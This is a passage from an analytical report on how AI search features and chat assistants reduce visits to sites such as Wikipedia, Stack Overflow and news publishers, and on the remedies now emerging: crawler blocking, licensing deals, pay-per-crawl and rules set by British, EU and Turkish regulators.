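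Chegg, an American homework-help company, reported an even faster fall. In February 2025 its chief executive said that visits by non-subscribers in January had been 49% lower than a year earlier, compared with a decline of 8% in the second quarter of 2024. Chegg blamed Overviews and sued Google, so it had a strong interest in that explanation. But students could also take their homework straight to ChatGPT, which Chegg had already said in 2023 was affecting its growth. Chegg's subscriber numbers had also been falling since the pandemic boom in online study ended.

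McPhee (2026), in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers*, reports that health charities are also losing traffic to Google's extensive AI summaries of health searches. Pages that explain the symptoms of a disease answer informational questions, the kind for which Google most often shows an Overview.

### What assistants send back

Page views from ChatGPT roughly tripled at Chartbeat's publishers in 2025, but all chatbots combined supplied less than 1% of page views. Search's share of traffic to North American publishers fell by nine percentage points in a year. Even if page views from all chatbots tripled, they would make up less than 3% of the total.

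Practical sites get somewhat more traffic per article from AI platforms than news sites do, though the numbers are small for both. Between January 2024 and early February 2026, AI platforms sent an average of 10.6 page views per article to home and garden sites, 8.6 to health sites, 8.5 to science and education sites, and 4.8 to news and media sites.

These counts miss some visits from assistants, because phone apps often don't pass on where a visit came from when someone taps a link. Chartbeat groups such visits with those from links in emails and private messages, as "dark social". Dark social grew from about 7% of traffic in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. If a third of that growth came from assistants' apps, assistants could be sending twice as many visits as recorded, though still far fewer than the sites had lost from search.

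### More machines among the visitors

Bots now make about 35% of Wikipedia's page views. The Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion views in 2025 by crawlers, AI bots and other automated visitors. Not all of these visitors collect text for AI companies, since search engines have crawled Wikipedia for decades.

Machine traffic has risen and fallen. According to Open Future, views by bots that identify themselves peaked at 5.9 billion in October 2023 and fell to 3.5 billion by March 2026. Views by automated visitors that don't identify themselves grew from about 0.9 billion a month after tracking began in 2021 to 4.5 billion in September 2025, then also declined somewhat.

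A bot's visit costs Wikipedia more than a person's. People mostly read popular pages, which nearby servers store temporarily. Bots also open obscure pages, and those requests often go to the main data center. Bots therefore account for 65% of the most expensive traffic, according to Wikimedia engineers.

Commercial publishers seem to get a smaller share of their traffic from AI bots. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, estimated that one in 31 visits to its customers' sites came from an AI bot in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in 200 in the first quarter. TollBit's count leaves out ordinary search crawlers, which Wikipedia's includes.

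Publishers often quote a crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for every visitor it sends. Open Future cites figures from the network company Cloudflare showing that Google's ratio rose from 2:1 in 2020 to 6:1 in 2024 and 18:1 by mid-2025. Henner cites a Cloudflare ratio of nearly 50,000:1 for Anthropic. Cloudflare sells services that let sites block crawlers or charge them, so it benefits when publishers find these ratios alarming.

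The ratio is a poor measure of lost visits because it also rises when a company crawls more. If Google's referrals fell by 20% while its ratio tripled from 6:1 to 18:1, Google must have fetched about 2.4 times as many pages. A company that downloads many pages to train a model but has few users will have a very high ratio, even if hardly anyone has stopped visiting websites because of it. One downloaded page can also contribute to a million answers, but it adds only one fetch to the ratio.

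Henner also cites click-through rates of 0.33% for AI chatbots and 8.6% for Google Search, and attributes them to Stanford research. They appear to be figures TollBit published in early 2025, when ChatGPT's web search was only a few months old. Shi and colleagues, who unlike TollBit had no related product to sell, found a much smaller gap between ChatGPT and Google.

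## Whether fewer visits mean less knowledge is produced

A site that loses half its readers may still publish as much as before, depending on who writes its pages and what they get out of it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes the worst case, in which people stop visiting websites, advertising income and donations disappear, authors write less or give up, and the language models that relied on their pages get worse too. The paper presents this as an extrapolation from current trends.

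The argument behind it has five premises:

1. Assistants depend on pages that people write.
2. People who use assistants make fewer visits to those pages.
3. Visits bring the editors, answerers, donors and revenue that sustain the pages.
4. Nothing else replaces what the visits brought.
5. Fewer or worse pages therefore get written, and the assistants' answers get worse as well.

The evidence is weaker for the later premises. Assistants clearly depend on pages written by people, both for training and for the results they read when they search. Visits have also fallen, at least from Google, though the role of AI Overviews in that decline is better documented than the role of chat assistants. The link between visits and writing is strong for sites that depend on advertising or on strangers' questions, but much less certain for Wikipedia. The last two premises are mostly projections.

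### The paradox of reuse

The worry is older than chatbots. In the 2010s Google began to answer some searches in a box on the results page, often with text from Wikipedia, and people feared that readers would read only the box. In 2015 Dario Taraborelli, then a researcher at the Wikimedia Foundation, called this the "paradox of reuse". As *Good Question!* (2026) summarizes it, the more useful a site's content becomes to outside systems, the less reason people have to visit the site and join the community that writes it.

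McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017) tested part of this in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, using a browser extension that could remove Wikipedia links and fact boxes based on Wikipedia from Google's results. Without Wikipedia, Google became worse for many searches, and people clicked on its results less often. Many of Wikipedia's readers came from Google, but the fact boxes significantly reduced those visits.

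*TWikiL* (2022), a paper about Wikipedia links on Twitter, states that fewer visitors should mean that the community of editors grows more slowly and makes fewer edits. The 2017 experiments were about how people search, so they can't establish this effect. It also isn't obvious that the answer boxes drew large numbers of readers away from Wikipedia, which recorded about as many page views in 2024 as in 2016.

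*The paradox of reuse, language models edition* extends the argument to forums, Reddit and academic papers, which developers also use to train models, and describes the models as undermining the sources they depend on.

### A model of a web that runs down

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) expresses the argument mathematically. Its central variable, *e*, is the share of a page's value that an AI search engine keeps without sending a visit back. The engine passes on every visitor when *e* = 0, as an old-fashioned search engine would, and none when *e* = 1.

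Publishers can respond to a higher *e* in three ways. They can block the engine's crawlers and rely on income from subscriptions or licenses. They can stay open but produce less, because they earn less. Or they can switch to material that goes out of date quickly, such as live data, because pages that stay current are the most useful to an engine. Blocking has a fixed cost, but its benefit grows with the quality of a publisher's material, so the publishers with the best material block first.

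The amount of useful content that crawlers can still reach, N, then changes according to

change in N = n × N × (1 − N ÷ K) − λ × N

K is the maximum possible amount of content, n is the rate at which publishers' income turns into new content, and λ is the rate at which existing content loses its value. As *e* rises, n falls and λ rises. While n is larger than λ, the amount of content settles at K × (1 − λ ÷ n). Once λ is larger, it shrinks towards zero.

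Peyronnet gives one set of example values. Putting them into the formula produces these results:

| Share of value the engine keeps | Content that remains, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 16% | 87% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 72% | 17% |
| 74% | 0% |

The fall steepens after 70% because that is where the best publishers start to block.

A company that had no competitors and cared about its answers in the long run would stop at about 54%, since it needs the pages too. The figure rises to about 62% with two such companies and to 69% with five, because each company takes the full loss from holding back but shares the benefit with its rivals. Companies that care only about today's answers may go past the point of collapse.

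The table doesn't show what would follow from the 16% fall in clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, or from the halving of Google visits at Chartbeat's publishers, because *e* covers more than lost clicks. The example values also don't come from measurements of the web. Peyronnet chose them so that every part of the model would have an effect.

The collapse also follows partly from the model's assumption that only income from visits pays for new open content, which means that nobody adds any at *e* = 1. This assumption is reasonable for a recipe site with advertisements but fits Wikipedia poorly, because its contributors are unpaid.

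Some sites that depended on visits have already closed. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that Bauer Media's German digital subsidiary announced in April that it would shut and cut 160 jobs. Bauer named lost clicks from AI Overviews as one of three causes. Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site, closed after 21 years. However, a few closures can't show how much less the whole web publishes, because websites also closed every year before AI Overviews.

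Other economic models have milder conclusions. *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024) proves that AI cannot displace human creators completely, because an AI with no human work to learn from would produce nothing worth paying for. But the proof allows the number of human creators to become very small. Peyronnet also cites a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI takes over the easy tasks, and training on people's contributions can raise overall quality. The disagreement is mostly about whether authors stop when their readers leave and whether the contributions that disappear were worth having, which are facts that cannot be derived from equations.

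### Wikipedia's editors

When the Wikimedia Foundation announced a fall in Wikipedia's page views, it warned that with fewer visits "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. The foundation was right to hedge, because the evidence on editing is weak.

Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, compared twelve language editions of Wikipedia from January 2021 to January 2024. Six, including English, Arabic and Italian, were in languages whose speakers mostly had access to ChatGPT. The other six, including Russian, Farsi and Vietnamese, were in languages spoken mainly where ChatGPT was unavailable for most or all of that time. In the year after ChatGPT's launch, page views and visitor numbers rose, but by less in the languages whose speakers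 mostly had access to it. The numbers of edits and editors did not fall.

That smaller rise could be an early sign of substitution, or it could reflect differences between the editions. Tigrinya Wikipedia, for example, has little in common with English Wikipedia. The study also ended before AI Overviews launched and before ChatGPT had its current web search, so it provides little evidence about the present.

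Losses on particular articles may not show up in totals, so Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked at 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020. They asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time, to write an encyclopedia article for each title, and measured how similar it was to Wikipedia's. If ChatGPT replaces Wikipedia anywhere, it should do so on subjects where their articles are most alike.

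Once ChatGPT launched, articles up to six months old that resembled ChatGPT's version received about 29,000 fewer views and 7 fewer edits a month than those that didn't, after accounting for the earlier gap between the two groups. The difference in views is clear, but the difference in edits is uncertain because its margin of error runs from about 14 fewer to slightly more than zero. Among articles older than about ten months, there was no detectable effect on edits.

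Even the result for views may not be an effect of ChatGPT. The articles that resembled ChatGPT's output had about as many readers and edits after the launch as before, and the gap opened mainly because the others gained both. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, before people created nearly all of these new articles, so it probably did worst on sudden events. If the big news stories of 2023 attracted more interest than those of 2022, a gap could have opened without ChatGPT.

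Editing on English Wikipedia began falling long before chat assistants appeared. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analyzed almost 25 years of edits and found that monthly edits peaked around 2007. Edits to articles have since fallen by about 55%, and the number of people making them by about 69%. Wikipedia's readership kept growing for years after that peak, so a large audience is not enough to keep editors.

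They also compared edits to discussion and policy pages with edits to articles before and after ChatGPT's launch. Policy page edits fell by 22% relative to article edits, but the longer trend didn't change. Because article edits were the baseline, this comparison can't show whether ChatGPT reduced article editing.

The same paper cites a study by Wagner and Jiang that found a significant relationship between how many people read Wikipedia and how many contribute. But contributors may also attract readers by improving the articles. A small core of editors does much of the editing, and many of them have been there for years. A loss of visitors would probably first reduce the number of newcomers, and the core might not shrink noticeably until its members retired.

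### Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, the link between visits and writing is much more direct. The site publishes its users' questions, so when someone asks an assistant instead of the forum, the site gets one fewer contribution.

Two early studies found that activity on question-and-answer sites dropped soon after ChatGPT's launch. In *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025), Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar forums in Russia and China, where ChatGPT wasn't officially available. After six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to those forums. The estimate in an earlier version was 16%. In *AI Rules?* (2024), Gordon Burtch and colleagues found that visits and questions declined on sites in the Stack Exchange network, to which Stack Overflow belongs, but not in comparable Reddit communities. They suggest that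 Reddit held up because people also go there to socialize.

The later counts make those declines look small. PPC Land took them from Stack Exchange's public database:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

In July 2026 people asked 1,442 questions, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month. The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall is probably a little steeper.

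ChatGPT can't have started Stack Overflow's decline, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates to around 2014. The site had a reputation for treating newcomers harshly, and in one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained downvotes. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that the site's moderators went on strike in 2023 and that its rules on AI content later changed, so one can't attribute everything that happened after 2022 to AI.

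These causes seem too small to explain most of the loss. From 2020 to 2022, questions fell by about 15% a year. At that rate, the site would have received just over 800,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. That rate may overstate the earlier decline, because the pandemic had made 2020 unusually busy. The strike ended in August 2023, so it is unlikely to have caused the 73% drop in questions between 2024 and 2025. Assistants that answer programming questions are by far the most plausible main cause.

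A forum can also decline faster as it empties. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, model this with a chatbot that becomes less useful as its training ages and a forum that becomes less useful as people leave it. In their example, the chatbot is worth 3 to each user just after training, and its value halves every round. The forum is worth 1 if everyone uses it and close to 0 if almost nobody does. Nearly everyone starts with the chatbot. If the company never retrains it, after the sixth round users have gained less in total than they would have with the forum alone, and they no longer have a busy forum to return to.

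The name comes from a paradox about traffic, in which a new road can make every journey slower. But in the same example, a company that maximizes its profit retrains its chatbot in 7 of 20 rounds, and users end up better off than without the chatbot. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases the most profitable choice can harm users. They also assume that retraining fully restores the chatbot, however few people still write on the forum, so their model doesn't test whether an empty forum makes the chatbot worse. Users in the model suffer because the forum is empty and the chatbot is out of date.

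### Were the lost questions worth keeping?

If assistants mostly took over questions that a forum has already answered many times, such as how to reverse a list, the number of questions could fall sharply while the site gained almost as much new knowledge as before. Reeves, Yin and Simperl cite a study of Stack Exchange by Sanatizadeh and colleagues that offers some support for this. It found that the questions became better and more complex as their number fell.

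That was early in the decline, when people were still posting most of the questions. Stack Overflow received about 111,000 questions a month in 2022, and by July 2026 the monthly number had fallen to about 1.3% of that. The objection can explain the whole loss only if nearly 99 of every 100 questions in 2022 were dispensable. Many probably were, but it is unlikely that only about 1 in 100 dealt with a new bug or an undocumented feature. People presumably still run into such problems and now solve them with an assistant, where nobody else can read the solution.

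Contributors may also stop for reasons unrelated to visits. On the photography site Unsplash, people uploaded fewer pictures and left more often after their photographs became part of an AI training dataset, according to a study by Peukert and colleagues that *Good Question!* cites. If people object to this use of their work, sending them more visitors might not bring them back.

### Why Reddit gained comments

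Reddit is the best evidence that AI answers don't always reduce participation. Google's rules allow ordinary search results to include Reddit communities devoted to adult content but bar AI Overviews from citing them, so *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* uses these communities as a comparison for the rest. Zhang, Cui and Zhang followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and counted exposure to Overviews from August 15, 2024, when Google extended them to six more countries.

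| | Comments a day before | Comments a day after |
|---|---|---|
| General communities | 105.4 | 114.5 |
| Adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 |

The general communities gained 9.2 comments a day while the adult ones lost 3.4, so the estimated effect of Overviews is 12.6 comments a day, or 12.0% of the general communities' starting level. The number of people commenting rose by a similar 12.4%. More than a quarter of the estimated effect on comments comes from the decline in the adult communities, which may have had causes specific to those communities.

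Communities where people share opinions and experiences gained 17.6 comments a day, and those that mainly offer facts gained 7.7. This may be because an Overview is enough for someone who wants to know the capital of France, but not for someone who wants to know what it is like to live there. The second person may follow a link to a discussion and join in.

The result doesn't transfer easily to other sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that Reddit is among the sources Overviews cite most often and that it has a data-sharing agreement with Google. Most encyclopedias and forums have neither advantage. Although people joined more discussions, the researchers found no clear effect on the number of new posts.

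The gain may not have lasted either. After Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, the extra gain in comments for experience-based communities disappeared, and their extra gain in commenters shrank by 59%. People who can ask the search engine follow-up questions have less need to read the discussion. Google has since combined Overviews with AI Mode, so the 12% figure may already be out of date.

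### Fewer writers with better tools

Even if contributors leave, those who remain might write more with a model's help. The best evidence comes from Korean Wikipedia, where editors had complained of a shortage of contributors long before ChatGPT. One editor estimated that it had about 10% as many articles as English Wikipedia but only 2.5% as many active contributors.

In April 2025 the Korean community released WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English articles and to draft new ones from search results. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, found that only 55 editors used it in its first ten months. They produced 7,607 articles with it, about 138 each, which made up 11.1% of all new articles. The tool accounted for 27% of all the text that people added. The articles were longer than comparable ones, and people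 read them.

However, the editors soon produced articles faster than the community could check them. They organized extra reviews and eventually limited how much anyone could use the tool. WikiVault made articles easier to write but not much easier to check, and checking still needs people who know the subject and the rules. Most of its users were experienced editors, so its use hasn't shown that a model can replace the newcomers a site loses when visits fall.

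WikiVault also worked mainly by translating what English Wikipedia's volunteers had already written, which kept their choices about what to include. The translations are very useful to someone who reads only Korean, but they add little to what people know in total. If the English volunteers stopped, Korean editors would have less to translate. English Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, decided in March 2026 to block text written by language models.

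Money, such as license fees from AI companies, could also replace some of what sites lose when they get fewer visits. Those fees can pay a newspaper's reporters, but it is harder to see how they would bring back volunteers who used to answer strangers' questions.

### Whether the answers get worse

So far there is little sign that a shortage of new pages has harmed the assistants. Questions on Stack Overflow fell by more than 90% between 2022 and 2025, while language models became much better at programming. They still had the site's archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. If someone has written documentation for a new tool, an assistant with web search can also read it on the day it comes out.

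Any damage would probably appear first in narrow subjects. Peyronnet cites research by Fan and colleagues, who found that training models without the pages of publishers who object to crawling did not harm their general knowledge, but did harm their knowledge of specialized fields when major publishers opted out. This is plausible because thousands of pages repeat the date of a famous treaty, while a rare side effect of a drug may appear on only three. About 25% of the thousand most popular sites already restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million.

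Text written by models is another possible source of harm. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) explains that when developers retrain models on the output of earlier ones, unusual material disappears first, and the results become less varied and less accurate. The severity depends on how much generated text ends up in the training data. Developers can presumably limit the problem by keeping their older human text and filtering what they add. That would protect a model's style and its knowledge of the past, but it wouldn't supply facts that nobody has written down.

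AI companies also have a source of new knowledge that Stack Overflow never had. When a programmer tells an assistant that its code failed and pastes in the version that worked, the company may be able to use that conversation to improve its next model. *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* argues that people who use AI tools still benefit others in this way, much as they did by posting answers on Stack Overflow. If so, the assistants' answers could keep improving while the public pages get worse. Anyone can still read an old Stack Overflow answer for free, but this new knowledge would belong to the company, which could raise its prices sharply or stop serving ordinary customers.

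## What can take the place of a visit

Visits bring a site money and the occasional contributor. They also bring it attention, because readers see its name and perhaps a second article. The site also learns about its readers, for example which pages they finish and which ones lead them to subscribe.

Sites need these in different proportions, so a payment from an AI company could make up for most of a recipe site's losses but not for Stack Overflow's.

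### Refusing the crawlers

A site uses robots.txt, a text file that crawlers are supposed to read first, to list the crawlers it doesn't want. AI companies use different crawlers for different jobs. The crawler names in this table come from *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2026).

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic | What a site gets by blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
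| Collecting text for training | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Its new pages stay out of future training data |
| Finding pages for search | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot | The assistant is less likely to find or cite its pages |
| Opening a page for a user | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | The assistant can't open its pages while answering |

A newspaper that doesn't want its articles used for training but wants referrals can therefore block GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot. Blocking GPTBot doesn't remove what a model has already learned, and it doesn't cover copies of the articles on other sites. Blocking OAI-SearchBot may not keep a site out of ChatGPT, since ChatGPT also seems to get results from services that copy Google's.

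A robots.txt file is a request that crawlers can ignore. Zhao and Berman cite experiments by Kim and colleagues in which crawlers obeyed strict instructions less often than mild ones, and some AI crawlers rarely checked the file. To enforce a block, a site has to recognize the crawler and refuse to send it the page.

Google was a harder case because one crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both ordinary search and AI Overviews. A site that blocked it would disappear from Google's results, according to heise online's *EU opens proceedings against Google*. A site could instead forbid Google to show previews of its text, but then its ordinary link appeared without a description. Another setting, Google-Extended, covers training and products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant, but according to Search Engine Journal it never controlled AI Overviews or AI Mode.

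In June 2026, under pressure from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Google began testing a separate switch in Search Console that lets site owners opt out of its AI search features. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports that every site is included unless its owner opts out. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* says that sites that opt out will get no traffic from these features, and that Google won't use the choice to rank them elsewhere in search.

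If an encyclopedia used the switch to keep its pages out of the Overview, Google could still write an answer about the Treaty of Nystad from other pages and place it above the encyclopedia's link. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the top ordinary result got about half as many clicks when there was an Overview above it. The encyclopedia would probably still miss out on most of the clicks lost when an Overview appears, and it would also give up any clicks on its link inside the Overview.

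Opting out makes more sense for a site with something no other site has, such as an exclusive interview, at least until other sites repeat it. It would also work better if every site on a subject opted out together, but then each could gain by opting back in.

### What happened to publishers that blocked

Zhao and Berman studied 30 large news publishers, including CNN, the BBC and the New York Times. Roughly 80% of them blocked an OpenAI crawler, starting in mid-2023. The researchers compared publishers that had just blocked a crawler with those that hadn't yet or never did.

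In the 12 weeks after blocking, total visits fell by about 10%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 17%. These figures came from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic, and may include bots. In Comscore's records of American households, which cover only people, the estimated fall was similar, but the margin of error ran from a 20% fall to a 2% rise. With two other statistical methods, the estimated falls in human visits were about 3% and 0.5%, neither distinguishable from zero. The fall in total visits was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

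In their checks, Zhao and Berman found that traffic at the blocking publishers hadn't been falling beforehand relative to the others, and they saw no similar fall when they used randomly chosen blocking dates. Of the 25 sites that blocked, 17 changed nothing else in their robots.txt files, and none of the other eight changed their rules for search engines.

Blocking still seems unlikely to have reduced these publishers' human readership by a tenth. Most of them blocked in 2023, when ChatGPT sent very few people to websites. Even in 2025, all chatbots combined supplied less than 1% of page views at Chartbeat's publishers. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots may also have stopped mentioning the publishers, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking a training crawler affects only later models, so this effect would probably take longer than 12 weeks to appear. A drop in bot visits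 is a more likely explanation for much of the fall in traffic.

The study therefore provides only weak evidence that blocking drives readers away, and no evidence that it brings them back. It also found that after August 2024, traffic to the 30 publishers fell by about 13% relative to large shopping sites. Blocking can't address this loss, which was mostly in direct visits rather than visits from Google.

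### Selling access

Some publishers have sold AI companies the right to use their work. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, about 1% of the newspaper's revenue. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year. Most other agreements have no published price.

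These payments depend on what the text is worth to the buyer, which may have little to do with how many visits the seller has lost. A large newspaper has years of articles and lawyers to negotiate for it. A small history site may have lost a bigger share of its readers, but an AI company that needs an account of the Great Northern War can easily find one elsewhere.

About 400 publishers, including the Washington Post and the Financial Times, take part in a Google pilot for licensing news to its AI products, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Google is reportedly also testing payments for content used in AI Overviews and AI Mode. It has not published the amounts for either program.

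Wikipedia's license lets anyone reuse its text if they give credit and share any adaptations on the same terms, so the Wikimedia Foundation charges companies for convenient access rather than permission. Its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, gives them a fast and reliable feed of articles and changes, so they don't have to collect pages with crawlers. Google was one of its first customers, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are among the others. In the 2022–23 financial year, the service brought in about $3 million, less than 2% of the foundation's revenue. It can help pay for servers and may reduce the load on them, but it doesn't introduce anyone to editing.

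Pay-per-crawl is meant for sites too small to negotiate. Cloudflare introduced a version in July 2025. The site sets a price, and a crawler that agrees to pay it gets the page. Otherwise, the crawler receives the price and a standard web code, 402, which means "Payment Required".

The system works only if crawlers identify themselves accurately and their owners are willing to pay for the page. It also does little against Google, because a site that charged Googlebot would risk its place in ordinary search. Cloudflare and several publishers therefore wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI.

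### What a fetch would have to cost

Suppose advertising earns sites an average of 2 cents per visit, a made-up figure, and that ChatGPT searches the web to answer 1,000 questions that people would otherwise have typed into Google. At the rates in Shi and colleagues' data, those Google searches would have led to about 510 visits. At the lower estimate for ChatGPT, its answers would lead to 54. Sites would lose 456 visits, or $9.12 in advertising revenue.

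In the donated conversations, ChatGPT retrieved 28.4 pages and cited 4 links on average in each reply that used search. The price needed to make up for the lost $9.12 depends on what the company pays for.

| What the company pays for | Payments per 1,000 answers | Price needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| Every page retrieved | 28,400 | 0.03 cents |
| Every link cited | 4,000 | 0.23 cents |
| Only fresh downloads, if 1 in 10 pages needs one | 2,840 | 0.32 cents |
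| Only fresh downloads, if 1 in 100 pages needs one | 284 | 3.2 cents |
| Fetches for answers from memory | 0 | No price is enough |

Charging per download works badly when a company stores its own copies, as OpenAI does, because one download can then be used for many answers. Charging per use would avoid this problem, but the site would have to trust the company's count.

The total loss per answer is small, at just under a cent. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. If 6.1% of them led to a search, and each of those replaced a Google search, the loss would be about $500 million a year. The true figure could be far lower, because many would not have replaced a Google search, and because the loss would be only $2 per 1,000 answers at the higher estimate of ChatGPT's referrals. ChatGPT's growth since then would raise the figure.

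Even if the payments added up to the right total, they would go to the wrong sites. A page that a person would have opened loses 2 cents when the visit doesn't happen but earns only 0.03 cents each time ChatGPT retrieves it, so it would need about 62 retrievals to make up for one lost visit. Pages that nobody would have opened earn the same 0.03 cents, which might encourage people to publish many pages just for machines to fetch. If one visitor in 1,000 buys a $100 subscription, an average visit is worth another 10 cents, so a price based on advertising alone would be much too low.

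### Getting cited

Many companies now try to get assistants to cite them more often, which is called generative engine optimization. It resembles the older practice of trying to rank higher on Google. Typical advice is to answer a likely question near the top of the page and include statistics or quotations that a model can easily reuse.

Companies can't easily tell whether such changes work. Over twenty runs of the same question, Jiang and colleagues saw ChatGPT 5.5 Instant retrieve 132 different pages on average, so a company that rewrites a page and then sees it cited may just have been lucky. Websites recurred more often than individual pages, so a site may gain more from being useful across a subject than from perfecting one article. Jiang and colleagues also advise testing again whenever the model changes.

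A citation brings some attention, and a reader who keeps seeing a newspaper's name might eventually subscribe. But it doesn't bring a visit unless the reader has a reason to click. Shi and colleagues suggest that readers might click to examine detailed evidence, use an interactive tool or complete a transaction. An article whose main point fits in a sentence offers none of these reasons, however often ChatGPT cites it. A reply also has room for only a few links, so citation can't help every site at once.

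Publishers can also try to earn more from the people who still visit. Zhao and Berman found that the number of advertising and tracking components on news pages grew by about 50% relative to large shopping sites after ChatGPT's launch. Buttons, forms and other interactive elements grew by 68%. The number of articles didn't grow, so publishers don't seem to have used models to write more of them. More advertising might make up for some lost visits, but it could also annoy the remaining readers. Abu-Fadel reports that some publishers are promoting newsletters and subscriptions, which let them reach readers without Google.

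### Britain's rules for Google

In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for Google without first finding that it broke the law. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), published on June 3, requires Google to credit sources clearly, explain how it uses sites' pages, and let sites withhold their pages from its AI answers and from training.

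Google must also tell sites how often people saw and clicked their links in its AI features, separately from ordinary search. This gives sites back a little of what they used to learn about their readers, but not what those readers read next or whether they came back.

Abu-Fadel reports that DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the CMA that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89%. Many publishers wanted separate switches for training and for use in answers. Several also wanted to choose between AI Overviews and AI Mode, because they may feel unable to leave Overviews, which appear at the top of the results page. Others argued that a switch would be of little use without rules on payment.

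Google argued that AI Overviews and AI Mode were becoming a single experience, so separate switches would make little sense. For its products outside search, it warned of free-riding, where a publisher refuses to let Google train on its articles but still wants traffic from the model's answers. It also objected that the rules could restrict it more than its close AI rivals. This objection has some merit because the rules don't apply to ChatGPT, but OpenAI doesn't control most people's access to the web.

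The CMA sided with publishers on some points and with Google on others. It required control over individual pages, so a newspaper will be able to withhold its investigations but leave in its cinema listings. The CMA saw no evidence for Google's claim that this would mean constantly recrawling pages. It also extended the switch to cover fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model to a task, after publishers warned that Google could otherwise use fine-tuning to get around the switch. It decided not to require a separate switch for each AI feature, because that would make the controls more complicated.

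The CMA concluded that separate crawlers would work about as well as better switches but cost more. Publishers had replied that the extra crawling would cost each of them little, but the CMA answered that small costs add up across all the sites in Google's index. It also left Google free to use open datasets that anyone can download, although many publishers fear that these will contain pages they have withdrawn.

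The CMA postponed a decision on payment. It expects the switch to help publishers bargain, because they can now threaten to leave, and says it will consider further measures if they don't get a fair deal. A single publisher's threat is probably weak as long as Google can answer from someone else's page, but a threat by most of a country's newspapers would be much stronger.

Google has nine months, until early March 2027, to comply in full. The CMA said in its announcement that it expected important parts of the controls to be available well before then. It also said that Google must publish a compliance report every six months for the first year.

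### The European Union and Turkey

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google in December 2025. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) describes two concerns: that Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and creators, and that it gives itself access to content that rival AI developers can't get. That content includes videos on YouTube, which Google owns.

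Google replied that the case "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever", Fortune's *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems* (2025) reports. In *EU opens antitrust investigation into Google’s AI practices*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that a compulsory opt-out would amount to telling Google to stop using modern AI in search while smaller rivals kept using it. That overstates the effect, because Google could still use every page whose owner did not opt out. But if enough good sites opted out, the answers would get worse for the people who like them.

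The Commission has since been trying to find out whether Google's new switch solves the problem. In July, it sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they planned to use the switch and what would persuade them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Low use could mean that publishers are content with AI search or that they are afraid of disappearing from the most visible part of the page, and usage figures alone couldn't show which.

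Five French publishing and marketing groups added a complaint on October 29, 2026, three months after AI Overviews reached France. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that the groups' public statement contains no traffic figures. The Commission has set no deadline, and it could impose binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue. Stanciuc (2026), in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, reports that a French press association had separately asked the national competition authority in August to make Google pay for AI Overviews.

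Turkey has addressed payment in principle. Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, reports that the country's competition board adopted a temporary order on October 8 while it investigates. The order requires Google to let news publishers leave its AI answers without losing visibility in search, to avoid discriminating among them, and to offer terms that reflect the economic value of their content. The announcement doesn't include a method for calculating that value or a deadline.

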